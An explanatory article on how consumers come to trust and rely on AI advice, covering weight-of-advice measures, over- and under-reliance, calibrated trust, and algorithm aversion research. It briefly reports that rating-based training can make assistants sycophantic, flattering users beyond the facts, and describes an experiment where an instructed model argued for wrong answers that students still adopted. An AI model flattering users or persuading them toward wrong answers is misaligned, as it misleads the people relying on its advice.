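# How Consumers Come to Trust and Rely on AI Advice and Recommendations

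## What trust in AI advice means and how it is measured

Trust in AI advice is a person's belief that an AI system will give good advice. Consumers get such advice from recommender systems, which predict what a user will like and rank films, products or posts accordingly, and from AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which answer questions in conversation. Psychologists, computer scientists and marketing researchers study how this belief forms, how it affects what people do, and how well it matches the quality of the advice.

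Suppose a student with $900 to spend on a laptop describes her needs to an AI assistant, and it recommends a model. Her trust is an attitude, the belief that the assistant gives good advice about laptops, and a researcher would measure it with a questionnaire. Her reliance is a behaviour, buying the recommended laptop, which the researcher could check from the receipt. Either can occur without the other. She might doubt the assistant but buy the laptop anyway because the sale ends tonight, or she might think highly of the assistant and still buy the model her brother has.

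Suppose she shops this way for three years, and finds that she can no longer compare two specification sheets herself and has forgotten which review sites are any good. Her reliance has become dependence, meaning that it is hard to do without because her own ability, habits or alternatives have weakened. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes over-reliance, which happens in a single judgment, from "overdependence", a lasting pattern of putting a machine's judgment in place of one's own. A shopper can over-rely on bad advice when buying one laptop without being dependent, and she can become dependent on an adviser that has never been wrong.

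### How the two systems produce advice

A recommender system starts from records of what each user has clicked, bought, rated or watched to the end. In one common design, the software gives each user and item a list of numbers, and adjusts the numbers until combining a user's list with an item's list reproduces the recorded choices. Two people with similar histories end up with similar lists, so the system can predict how one of them will respond to a laptop that only the other has looked at. It then scores the catalogue, often using a fast method to cut millions of items to a few hundred and a more careful one to rank those, and displays the top-ranked items. The score is typically the predicted chance of a click or a purchase, sometimes combined with the operator's other goals, such as profit margin. A high rank therefore means that the user will probably choose the laptop, which may not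 be the best one for her.

An AI assistant runs on a large language model, a program trained on a vast body of writing to predict the next word or piece of a word. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of its answers, so that it produces the kind of reply raters prefer. When the student asks about laptops, the model generates its reply piece by piece, basing each piece on her question and the text so far. Many assistants also search the web and add the results to the text they work from. The student gets a recommendation with reasons, and she can argue with it. Training on ratings has a side effect that matters for trust. Ibrahim and colleagues cite evidence that raters often prefer confident-sounding answers whether or not they are correct, and that such training can strengthen sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the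 user more than the facts support.

### The judge-advisor task

To find out how far advice moves people, researchers need to know where they stood before they got it. The judge-advisor task, which psychologists first used to study advice between people, supplies this. The participant, or "judge", makes a numerical estimate alone, say of the price of an old laptop. She then sees an adviser's estimate. Finally she gives a second estimate, which may or may not differ from her first, and in some experiments she earns money for accuracy. The weight of advice is the distance she has moved towards the advice, as a fraction of the distance she could have moved:

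weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a judge first estimates $100, the adviser says $160, and the judge settles on $130, the formula gives (130 − 100) / (160 − 100) = 30/60 = 0.5. A judge who ignores the advice scores 0, and one who adopts it fully scores 1. The formula is undefined when the judge's first estimate equals the advice, because the denominator is zero.

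A weight of 0.5 means the final estimate is the average of the two initial ones. Averaging is a good default when both parties are about equally well informed and their errors are independent. Suppose the laptop is worth $140. The judge's first estimate was $40 too low and the adviser's was $20 too high, but their average is only $10 too low because errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

Most people move less than that. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 346 effect sizes from 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and found an average weight of 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.42). When they tested several possible predictors together, only what participants had heard about the adviser had an independent effect. Participants moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested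 it would be poor, 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when it suggested the advice would be good. Participants' age, gender and culture made no detectable difference.

Bailey and colleagues could code the actual accuracy of the advice for only 35% of the effect sizes, so they left it out of the joint model. The data therefore don't quite establish that reputation matters and accuracy does not. They also found signs of publication bias, which would put the true average somewhat below 0.39. Scoring inflates the average too, because researchers usually record a judge who moves *away* from the advice as a 0 rather than as a negative number. Every study in the analysis predates ChatGPT, and the average mostly describes how people treat a number from an anonymous adviser. It may be a poor guide to how they treat several paragraphs of fluent argument.

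The task has nonetheless become a standard tool for studying AI, partly because experimenters can keep the numerical advice the same and change only whether they attribute it to an algorithm or a person. People show algorithm appreciation when they give the same advice more weight if they are told it comes from an algorithm rather than a person. Algorithm aversion is the preference for human advice, or for one's own judgment, over an algorithm's advice that is at least as good.

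### Over-reliance and under-reliance

The weight of advice measures how far people move toward the advice. Whether they should have moved depends on who was right, so many experiments with AI use questions with a known correct answer and a few options. The judge picks an option, sees the advice, and picks again. Her first answer and the advice can each be right or wrong, which makes four cases.

In an invented data set, a shopper answers 100 questions such as "Which of these two laptops has the longer battery life?" Her first answers are right on 60 of them, and the assistant is right on 80.

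| Her first answer | Advice | Questions | She ends with the advised answer | She ends with the other answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 50 | 50 (they already agreed) | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 6 (over-reliance) | 4 (correct self-reliance) |
| Wrong | Right | 30 | 21 (correct reliance on the AI) | 9 (under-reliance) |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 10 (they already agreed) | 0 |

Over-reliance is following advice that is wrong. On ten questions the shopper was right and the assistant was wrong, and she switched to the assistant's answer on six of them, so her rate of over-reliance is 6/10, or 60%. Under-reliance is rejecting advice that is right when one's own answer is wrong. On 30 questions she was wrong and the assistant was right, and she rejected the advice on nine of them, so her rate of under-reliance is 9/30, or 30%. Many papers instead report how often people chose correctly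 in these cases. Under the formulas in *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), her "relative self-reliance" is 4/10 and her "relative AI reliance" is 21/30.

These calculations leave out the 60 questions on which the shopper and the assistant agreed from the start. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) argue for this exclusion in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* because, when a person's first answer, the advice and the final answer are all the same, nobody can tell whether she relied on the AI or on herself. They also give an ethical reason for recording the first answer, which is that it matters whether AI advice led someone to abandon a correct answer or she would have been wrong without it.

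An older approach counts every wrong recommendation that becomes the final answer as over-reliance, including the ten where the shopper was already wrong. The same behaviour then gives an over-reliance rate of 16 out of 20, or 80%. Under-reliance falls to 9 out of 80, or about 11%, because the denominator now includes all the correct advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments. Ten used the older approach, ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach, and two sorted the AI's influence into beneficial and detrimental. Published over-reliance rates are comparable only if they have the same denominator.

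### Why following advice often is not over-reliance

The shopper's final answer matched the assistant's on 87 of the 100 questions. That figure overstates her credulity, because she had already chosen the same answer herself on 60 of the 87. The advice corrected a mistake on another 21 and led her to abandon a right answer on the remaining six. Her score rose from 60 on her own to 75 with the advice.

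How often people follow AI advice is a poor measure of how good their decisions are. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) shows this with ten two-option decisions and an AI that is right on seven. Someone who follows every recommendation gets 70% right, and someone who rejects every one gets 30%. When people follow only some recommendations, their accuracy also depends on which ones they follow. A person who follows seven could get all ten decisions right if she picks the seven correct recommendations, but only four right if her seven include all three wrong ones.

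In the invented data, the shopper would have scored 80 if she had followed the assistant every time, five more than she did. So in one sense she followed it too little, even though her rate of over-reliance was 60%. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that such contradictions show the usual definition is faulty. They look only at disagreements, and say that a person over-relies if she sides with the AI more often than a rational decision-maker with the same information would. The shopper disagreed with the assistant 40 times and took its side 27 times. The assistant was right in 30 of those 40 disagreements. A rational decision-maker would take its side all 40 times if nothing about the questions helped her judge the advice, and 30 times if she could judge it perfectly. The shopper took its side less often than in either case,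 so on this definition she under-relied.

Guo and colleagues measure how many points each kind of mistake loses. With perfect judgment of the advice, she would have scored 90, missing only the ten questions that both she and the assistant got wrong. If she had still sided with the assistant 27 times, but on the best occasions, she would have scored 87. She scored 75. Of the fifteen points she lost, three come from following the advice too rarely, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss, and twelve from following it on the wrong occasions, which they call discrimination loss. (They scale both losses by the gain that combining person and AI could bring; this example uses raw points, which are easier to read.) Persuading her to follow the advice every time would recover five points, but she could recover the other ten only by telling good advice from bad.

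### Calibrated trust

Long before chatbots, engineers were familiar with the idea that trust should match an adviser's ability. In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See wrote about autopilots, ships and factories. They define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she has something to lose. Trust is well *calibrated* when it matches what the system can do. They use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds the system's abilities and "distrust" for trust that falls short of them. In one of their examples of overtrust, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Their examples of distrust include paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

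Their account includes two other properties that get less attention but are at least as useful. *Resolution* is how precisely trust distinguishes better systems from worse ones. A consumer who gives 5.0 out of 7 to an assistant that is right 60% of the time, and 5.2 to one that is right 95% of the time, has poor resolution. *Specificity* is whether trust attaches to particular functions and moments. The student's trust is specific if she trusts an assistant on processor speeds but checks today's prices herself, and if she reconsiders when the developer replaces the model. Someone whose trust is right on average but not specific will lose points as the shopper did, by following advice on the wrong occasions. For consumers, then, calibrated trust means trust that matches how accurate the adviser is on a given task at a given time.

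Lee and See also sort the evidence on which people base their trust into performance (what the system has done so far), process (how it works), and purpose (why its developers built it). Purpose deserves more thought in retail than in aviation because, while an airline and its autopilot's maker both want the plane to land safely, a retailer's recommender system may put the retailer's interests ahead of the shopper's.

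### Why questionnaires and behaviour diverge

Lee and See write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". In their model, beliefs shape trust, trust shapes an intention to rely, and circumstances then determine whether the person acts on that intention. A person may lack the time to use a system she trusts, or find that using it takes more effort than it saves. Her workload and her confidence in her own ability also affect whether she relies on it. People can also rely on advice from someone they do not trust. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a customer who does not trust her bank adviser but decides that taking the advice is still her best option.

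People's stated trust in an AI system is only loosely related to whether they follow its advice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between people's scores on a questionnaire about trusting and believing an AI system and their tendency to follow its recommendations. The scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in agreement with the advice, so a forecast of consumer behavior based on a trust survey would leave most of that variation unexplained.

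People's ratings of an assistant's accuracy sometimes have almost no link to whether they follow its advice. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), psychology students discussed five reasoning questions with GPT-4.5, a 2025 OpenAI model that the researchers had instructed to argue for assigned answers. In one experiment, the students did not see the correct answer after each decision. The assistant argued for the right answer in all four opening conversations with some students, and for the wrong answer in all four with others. Asked afterwards how often the assistant had said incorrect things, the students who had heard wrong answers gave an average of 4.0 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.0 among those who had heard right answers. Yet they adopted its answer to the fifth question 89% of the time, compared with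 90% for the other group.

Each student had felt especially unsure about the fifth question, which makes deferring to almost any adviser easier to understand. Jones and colleagues suggest that the students may also have been somewhat aware of the errors, but not enough to change what they did. Either way, a researcher who had only the questionnaire would have concluded that the students could tell a bad assistant from a good one, while their decisions alone would have led to the opposite conclusion.

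Behavioural measures are harder to apply outside the laboratory. A real shopper often has no first estimate, and Schoeffer and colleagues warn that making people state one may anchor them to it. In a conversation there may be no single piece of advice to accept or reject. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that an assistant can argue for both options, and that a user can accept its reasoning while rejecting its conclusion. With a recommender system, researchers cannot tell from purchase records alone what the user would have picked from an unranked list. Much personal advice has no correct answer. Ibrahim and colleagues propose judging such cases by whether the user reached her goal, if necessary weeks later. That would suit the student and her laptop better than a four-case table, though outcomes also depend on luck, since a well-chosen laptop can arrive broken.

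## What people think of AI advice before they have tried it

First-time users of an AI assistant haven't seen how good its advice is, so their trust depends on what they already believe about computers, the task and whoever else they could ask. Researchers measured such beliefs for two decades before AI assistants spread, and their results seem to conflict. In some experiments people gave a computer's advice more weight than a person's, and in others they rejected the computer's advice even when it was just as accurate. Most of these experiments predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The "algorithm" in them was often a simple statistical formula, and sometimes little more than a label on the advice.

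### One piece of advice, two labels

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, ran the judge-advisor task and changed only how they described the advice. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph. Everyone then received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound off. Some read that this was the average of earlier participants' guesses, and others read that an algorithm had computed it from those guesses. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm only averaged the guesses. People moved their guesses 45% of the way towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% when they thought it came from people.

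The gap was about as large when the researchers moved on to matters of taste:

| What participants estimated | Participants | Weight of "algorithm" advice | Weight of "human" advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's weight | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Songs' places on the coming week's Billboard chart | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| How much another person would like a possible date | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| A stranger's weight, with one other participant as the human adviser | 102 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

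The dating result would have surprised most researchers in the field. Logg and colleagues showed the materials to 119 academic researchers, many of them specialists in judgment and decision making, and asked them to predict the result, with a better chance at a $100 bonus for accurate predictions. On average, the researchers expected people to give human advice 0.14 more weight than the algorithm's.

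People who could choose their adviser leaned the same way. Of 52 participants offered advice from either an algorithm or another participant, 39 took the algorithm. In a further experiment, 403 people chose whose estimate would determine their bonus in a task about airline passenger numbers. A statistical model beat another participant by 88% to 12%, but it beat the participant's own judgment by only 66% to 34%. Some of what passes for aversion to algorithms may therefore be attachment to one's own opinion. (The model's description probably helped it, since participants read that "thoughtful analysts" had put it together.)

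People preferred the algorithm's advice but still relied on it too little. Logg and colleagues told another 671 people that the human advice came from one person, picked at random from 314, while the algorithm's advice drew on all 314. It would have been sensible for people to move their own estimates about halfway towards the single person's and nearly all the way towards the algorithm's, because one more guess adds next to nothing to 314. They moved 24% of the way towards the person's estimate and 34% of the way towards the algorithm's, so they underused both, especially the algorithm's.

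Seventy US national security professionals, who forecast more often in their jobs than the 301 laypeople in the same experiment, gave little weight to advice from either source. When the advice carried the algorithm label, their forecasts were less accurate than the laypeople's.

None of these participants had seen the algorithm make a mistake. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey showed in 2015 that people abandon an algorithm after seeing it err, but in those experiments too, people who had not yet seen it perform either preferred it or had no clear preference.

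### Tasks that seem to need a person

Consumer researchers found resistance to algorithmic advice in the same years. Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019), in *Let the Machine Decide*, describe six experiments with more than 56,000 participants. In one, they ran four Facebook advertisements, each offering dating or financial advice from a human or an algorithm. For dating, 2.1% of viewers clicked on the advertisement for the human adviser and 0.5% on the one for the algorithm. For finance, the figures were 1.8% and 1.6%. The contrast between the two topics is striking, even though a click shows curiosity more than trust and the four audiences may have differed, since Facebook's software helps determine who sees an advertisement.

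Castelo and colleagues argue that consumers believe machines are capable of logic but not intuition or feeling, and so expect poor advice from them on tasks that seem to require either. They tested this by describing one task, predicting the value of a stock index, in two ways. Participants' reliance on the algorithm averaged 0.41 when stock prices were described as depending on numerical indicators, and 0.22 when they were described as driven by feelings and intuition. The averages were nearly equal, at 0.40 and 0.36, among participants who had read that algorithms can create art and music and understand emotions.

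A line of advertising copy can shift such beliefs. Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2020) describes another of the team's Facebook tests, in which more people clicked on an advertisement for algorithmic dating advice when it included the claim that "objective, quantifiable data" is the best way to choose whom to date. *Interaction Context is Key* (Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe, 2025) pools experiments on ways to reduce algorithm aversion and lists this kind of reframing among the most promising.

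*Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2019) compared how people respond to health care from human and AI providers, using both real and hypothetical choices. People were less likely to use care from an AI and were willing to pay less for it. Differences in providers' performance also mattered less to them when the provider was automated, so advertising a better accuracy rate would help an AI less than it would help a doctor.

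Longoni and colleagues trace resistance to medical AI to "uniqueness neglect", a patient's worry that an AI will overlook what is particular about her case. They found stronger resistance among people who considered themselves more unique. The resistance disappeared when the care was for somebody else, when the AI's care was described as personalized, and when the AI only supported a human provider's decision. A general dislike of medical machines would not explain why the resistance depended on who was receiving the care.

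*Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision process* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2020), a reply to critics, clarifies that patients resist medical AI when other things are equal. Patients weigh their reluctance to use AI against a provider's other qualities, so someone who prefers a doctor to an equally good AI might still choose an AI that is clearly better.

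Longoni and Cian extended the argument to shopping in *Artificial intelligence in utilitarian vs. hedonic contexts* (2022). They found that consumers favour AI recommendations when practical qualities matter most and human ones when pleasure does, because people believe AI is better than humans at judging practical qualities but worse at judging pleasure. They called this the "word-of-machine" effect. If they are right, the student from the laptop example would prefer an AI assistant's advice on processors but a person's advice on perfume.

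### Capability and personal tailoring

Meta-analyses can test these explanations against far more data. They put every experiment on a common scale, Cohen's d. Here, d is the average response to AI minus the average response to a human, divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of responses). A negative d means people favoured the human on average. If d is −0.50 and responses follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen response to AI will be more favourable than a randomly chosen response to a human about 36% of the time, compared with 50% if d is zero.

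Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, pooled 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They propose that people prefer AI only when it seems more capable than a human and the task does not seem to need tailoring to the individual. According to MIT Sloan, where one co-author works, coders rated each study's setting on both conditions. People appreciated AI where both conditions held (d = 0.27, 95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.37) and were averse to it everywhere else (d = −0.50, interval −0.63 to −0.37). Predicting a product's sales meets both conditions. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) gives therapy and job interviews as cases where people want someone who can recognize their circumstances.

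People did not favor AI for tasks that seemed personal, even when it seemed more capable. In an analysis that excluded eight outliers, Qin and colleagues found d = −0.43 for these tasks, almost as negative as the −0.47 for impersonal tasks at which AI seemed less capable.

The framework fits the earlier experiments well, but this is largely expected because those of Logg, Castelo, Longoni and Cian are all in the pool. Coders, not the participants, rated capability, and the participants' own views may have differed. Even where both conditions held, 80% of new studies' effects should fall between −0.14 and 0.67, so some studies would still find mild aversion.

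Qin and colleagues also tested rival explanations. They had coders rate how much logical reasoning and how much emotion each task involved, then replaced one or both of the original conditions with these ratings. None of the three pairs they tested identified where people appreciate AI. For emotional tasks at which AI seemed more capable, d was 0.18, with an interval that included zero. This counts against the idea that emotion in itself makes people averse to AI.

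*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025), a second meta-analysis, also found little support for the objective–subjective distinction. Across 440 effect sizes from 76,142 participants, the average d was −0.21. Aversion was −0.19 for objective tasks and −0.26 for subjective ones, too close to tell apart. Whether the AI took account of people's uniqueness made no reliable difference either (−0.13 if it did, −0.24 if it did not). However, these comparisons are between studies that differ in many other ways. Castelo and colleagues changed only the description of one task, which is a sharper test of whether the description matters. The pooled data cast doubt only on how much of the variation between studies the distinction explains.

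The type of human that AI is compared with explains more. Zehnle and colleagues found a d of −0.27 when the alternative to AI was a human expert and 0.01 when it was a non-expert. This helps explain the opposite results on dating. In Logg and colleagues' study, each participant saw advice about a stranger's romantic tastes, credited either to an algorithm or to 48 ordinary people. Castelo and colleagues used an advertisement that offered advice to the reader personally. Logg and colleagues' participants therefore had no reason to defer to a human expert or to feel that they were a special case.

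The findings on robots conflict. Qin and colleagues found that appreciation was stronger for physical robots than for software, while Zehnle and colleagues found that robots were the least welcome form of AI, at −0.83, though that figure rests on only 13 effect sizes.

### Giving advice, taking action and having to decide

*From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) has the largest pool of participants of the three. It combined 287 effect sizes from 119,358 people, all from experiments comparing AI with a human equivalent, and found a mean d of −0.150 (95% interval −0.220 to −0.080). By the same conversion as before, the AI would come out ahead about 46% of the time. Acceptance was 0.475 higher where people saw the AI as more capable than humans, the largest effect of any feature, and 0.228 lower for tasks involving sensitive personal data.

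Acceptance was also 0.335 lower when the AI carried out a task itself than when it gave advice that people were free to ignore. This affects the average, because 153 of the 287 effect sizes concern AI that acts. When Li and colleagues compared the two roles without adjusting for other features, the gap was 0.171. Given the mix of studies, that gap implies a d of roughly −0.06 for AI that advises and −0.23 for AI that acts. Zehnle and colleagues' tables show similar values of −0.05 for AI with limited autonomy, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and −0.28 for AI with extensive autonomy. So on average, people initially view AI advice about as favorably as human advice, and much of the reluctance in the headline figures concerns handing over the decision.

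People can still resist AI advice when they have to decide whether to use it. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarizes a meta-analysis that separated bystanders, who only evaluate advice, from decision-makers, who must choose whether to follow it. Bystanders had no significant preference between AI and human content. Decision-makers generally preferred human advice, though less so when the decision had little to do with their own lives. The student might rate a laptop recommendation equally highly whether it came from an AI assistant or a salesperson, but prefer the salesperson's advice when spending her own $900.

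*Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) found no evidence of algorithm aversion. Participants evaluated answers to economic questions, with varying information about whether a human or an algorithm had written them.

The other meta-analyses don't settle whether people show more aversion to AI in their actions than in their opinions. Li and colleagues found raw averages of −0.174 for behaviour and −0.122 for attitudes, a difference that could be chance, but after adjusting for the other factors, they found acceptance 0.266 lower for behaviour than for attitudes. In Zehnle and colleagues' data, behaviour was if anything slightly less averse. One possible reason for the mixed results is that questionnaires, which record only what people say, can put them in the role of either a bystander ("Is this good advice?") or a decision-maker ("Would you follow it?").

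### How fast the reluctance is fading

Li and colleagues found that acceptance of AI rose by 0.020 per year of publication. At that rate, the mean gap of 0.150 between acceptance of AI and of humans would close in 7.5 years.

The 7.5-year estimate is very unreliable. The slope has a standard error of 0.009, so its 95% interval runs from about 0.002 to 0.038 a year, and closing the gap could take anywhere from four years to more than sixty. The 7.5 years would also start from the studies' average publication date, not from 2025, so some of that time has already passed. No one followed the same people over time, and studies from different years used different tasks and methods. Li and colleagues adjusted for many of those differences but could not adjust for all of them.

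A straight line may be the wrong shape as well. Zehnle and colleagues grouped their effect sizes by period, and split them into judgments (such as how competent the AI is), feelings and behaviour:

| Period of publication | Effect sizes | All responses | Judgments | Feelings | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2010 | 14 | −0.33 | −0.51 | −0.09 | −0.71 |
| 2010–2014 | 29 | −0.47 | −0.40 | −0.72 | no estimate |
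| 2015–2019 | 97 | −0.42 | −0.31 | −0.60 | −0.32 |
| 2020 onwards | 300 | −0.12 | 0.02 | −0.17 | −0.19 |

Overall aversion barely changed for years, then fell by 0.30 between the last two periods. Over about five years, that is a decline of 0.06 a year, three times Li and colleagues' slope. By the final period, people judged AI to be about as competent as humans, but they still felt somewhat worse about it and were somewhat less willing to use it. The early rows are based on too few effect sizes to tell us much about the trend.

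The data are also old, given how much the technology has changed. The newest papers in Qin and colleagues' pool date from 2022 and the newest in Zehnle and colleagues' from 2023, and researchers usually run an experiment a year or more before it appears in print, so hardly any of these participants can have had a modern AI assistant in mind. When Logg and colleagues asked 226 people what an algorithm is, the most common kind of answer (42%) was mathematics, an equation or a calculation. Someone who thinks of an algorithm that way has good reason to believe it cannot take account of her circumstances. An assistant that asks about her circumstances and refers to them in its answer might weaken the feeling of being overlooked that Longoni and colleagues identified. Acceptance could then rise much faster than we would predict by extrapolating from the older studies.

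Researchers have begun to test AI assistants themselves. In *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers to detect deepfake news?* (Fu and Hanaki, 2026), laboratory participants trying to spot AI-generated news relied more on advice from ChatGPT than on advice from their peers. The older studies already gave reason to expect little or no aversion here, because the peers were not experts.

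## How right and wrong answers change reliance

Once a person has used an adviser for a while, she can judge it by its record as well as her first impressions. Each answer she finds to be right or wrong is evidence about whether the next one will be right. Statisticians have a simple model of how such evidence should change a belief, which is a useful standard for judging how people respond.

### Trust as a running estimate

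Suppose an assistant has some fixed accuracy p, the chance that its next answer is right, and a user doesn't know what p is. A Beta distribution can describe her uncertainty. It is a curve over every possible value of p from 0 to 1, with a shape that depends on two positive numbers, α and β. Its height at p is proportional to

p^(α − 1) × (1 − p)^(β − 1)

and its average, α / (α + β), can stand for her trust. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief, tells her to multiply the curve by the probability of what she has just seen. A right answer had probability p, so it raises the first exponent by one. A wrong answer had probability 1 − p, so it raises the second. Updating is therefore just counting: she adds 1 to α for each right answer and 1 to β for each wrong one.

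Two hypothetical users both start out expecting 80% of the AI's answers to be right. The long-time user's belief is Beta(8, 2), as if she had seen ten answers, eight of them right. The new user's belief is Beta(2, 0.5), which has the same average but is based on the equivalent of only two and a half answers.

| | Long-time user | New user |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | Beta(8, 2): 80% | Beta(2, 0.5): 80% |
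| After one error | Beta(8, 3): 73% | Beta(2, 1.5): 57% |
| After four errors | Beta(8, 6): 57% | Beta(2, 4.5): 31% |
| After four right answers instead | Beta(12, 2): 86% | Beta(6, 0.5): 92% |

One error lowers the new user's trust as much as four errors lower the long-time user's, even though both would have scored the same on a questionnaire at the start. For both, an error also moves trust four times as far as a right answer does, because they already expected 80% of answers to be right, not because they are prejudiced against machines. After four errors, either user would need sixteen right answers in a row to get back to 80%.

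These numbers illustrate the arithmetic and were not fitted to anyone's behaviour. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, fitted a more flexible version to ratings from 39 people who worked with four simulated surveillance drones and rated their trust after each of 100 trials. The drones' threat detection was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable. In this version, a success adds one amount to α and a failure adds a different amount to β, and both amounts vary from person to person. For most participants, the amount added for a failure was larger.

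Unequal weights have a lasting effect. A user who counts successes and failures equally will eventually arrive at the adviser's true accuracy. In Guo and Yang's model, trust instead settles at

r × s / (r × s + (1 − r) × f)

where r is the system's reliability, s is the weight of a success and f is the weight of a failure. With s = 20 and f = 50, values that they use as an illustration, trust in a system that is right 90% of the time settles at 18/23, or 78%, however long the person uses it.

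The model was given each person's first ten trust ratings and every tenth one after that, and it predicted the others with a typical error of 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models. Some people did not fit the pattern. A few participants' trust swung widely throughout, and four reported almost no trust whatever the drones did. The same kind of model can also represent how trust passes from one person to another. *TIP* (2023), a model for teams of several people and robots, draws on reputation systems that let a buyer judge a seller she has never dealt with.

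Guo and Yang state that their model assumes the adviser's ability is constant and the user sees at once whether each answer was right. Both assumptions matter a great deal for AI advice.

### Leaving a better algorithm after seeing it err

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) provides the best-known evidence on how people respond to an algorithm's errors. In the first of its five studies, 361 people used application data to predict how well MBA students had done compared with their classmates. A statistical model did the same task. Depending on their group, participants first saw the model's results for 15 students, their own results, both or neither. They then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus for ten more students, at $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

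The model's forecasts would have earned participants $1.78 on average, and their own $1.38. People who had seen the model perform were nevertheless less likely to choose it, even if they had watched it beat them. The same thing happened when 354 others chose between the model and another person, and in two online studies where people's errors in ranking US states by airline passengers were nearly twice as large as the model's. (In the smaller of those online studies, the drop could be due to chance if we count only people who had seen the model win.)

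Participants who had seen no results thought that the model's forecasts fell within five percentiles of the correct answer 47% of the time and that their own did so 37% of the time. The bonuses imply that the true figures were about 18% and 14%, so both estimates were far too high, and people who saw the results were right to lower them. However, people who saw both sets of results lowered their estimate for the model by ten points, to 37%, and their estimate for themselves by only five, to 32%. They still thought the model was better, but most people who had seen the model perform bet on the human.

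The larger online study had 1,036 participants. Among those who expected the model to make more perfect predictions than they would, 63% bet on it if they hadn't seen it perform, compared with 55% if they had. So people don't abandon the algorithm only because they think a human is more likely to be exactly right. When Dietvorst and colleagues asked people to compare the model with human forecasters, they thought the model was better at weighing information consistently, but that humans were better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice.

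In field data on 221,000 insulin-dosing decisions, Lin found the opposite asymmetry in *Revisiting the Cause of Algorithm Aversion*, with patients more forgiving of the algorithm's errors than of their own. One possible reason is that patients choose whether to rely on the algorithm with every dose, while Dietvorst and colleagues' participants had to make one all-or-nothing choice. It is well established that errors reduce reliance, but whether they do so more for algorithms than for people seems to depend on the setting.

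### Advisers that improve

The Beta model counts errors but ignores their order, while people take it into account. In *Watch Me Improve* (2020), Berger, Adam and colleagues had 452 people forecast the number of calls to a call centre, with eight practice rounds and a ninth round for a bonus. The adviser was either "prediction software" or an "industry expert". Some participants met the adviser only in the ninth round, while others saw its forecast and the correct number in every practice round. The adviser's error stayed around 5.5% for some of those who saw the practice forecasts and fell from 12.0% to 4.5% for others.

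| What participants had seen of the adviser | Weight of advice, software | Weight of advice, human expert |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Eight forecasts with no improvement | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Eight forecasts with steady improvement | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Software that improved kept most of its influence, although its average error over the eight rounds was higher than the other version's (6.3% against 5.5%). Both versions were equally accurate in the last practice round, so participants were responding to the trend in accuracy.

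The fall from 0.75 to 0.40 was partly a correction rather than pure aversion. Berger and colleagues designed the advisers to be about as accurate as people in a pretest, whose own forecasts were off by 5.5% on average. Between equally good forecasters, a weight of about 0.5 is a sensible default. By that standard, people gave too much weight to software they had never seen and slightly too little to software they had watched make mistakes. The gap between software and expert in the middle row is only weak evidence of a double standard, because it fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

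In seven preregistered studies, Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022, *How to overcome algorithm aversion*) traced some of consumers' resistance to algorithms to the belief that algorithms can't learn. In experiments with 905 people, Milczarski, Borkowska and colleagues (2025, *No Algorithm Aversion in Improving AI*) found that the preference for humans over AI shrank when both improved over time, for tattoo design as well as for law, logistics and sales.

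*Preventing algorithm aversion* (Chacon, Kausel and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies, with 1,167 participants and real money at stake, in which people used algorithms more for financial and healthcare tasks when the algorithms were labeled "learning". This is useful if the algorithm is good, but any seller can add the label, and buyers would learn much more from seeing eight rounds of the algorithm's results.

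The order of errors should also matter to users of AI assistants. When a developer replaces the underlying model, a user's count of past errors may no longer reflect how well the assistant performs. A careful user would give old errors less weight than recent ones, which the simple Beta model does not do.

### Five conversations with an assistant

The advisers in these experiments gave only numbers, but an AI assistant also gives reasons, and it can give them for wrong answers. Jones and colleagues ran four experiments on how an assistant's track record affects reliance in conversation. When their students never saw the correct answers, they followed a consistently wrong assistant as readily as a right one.

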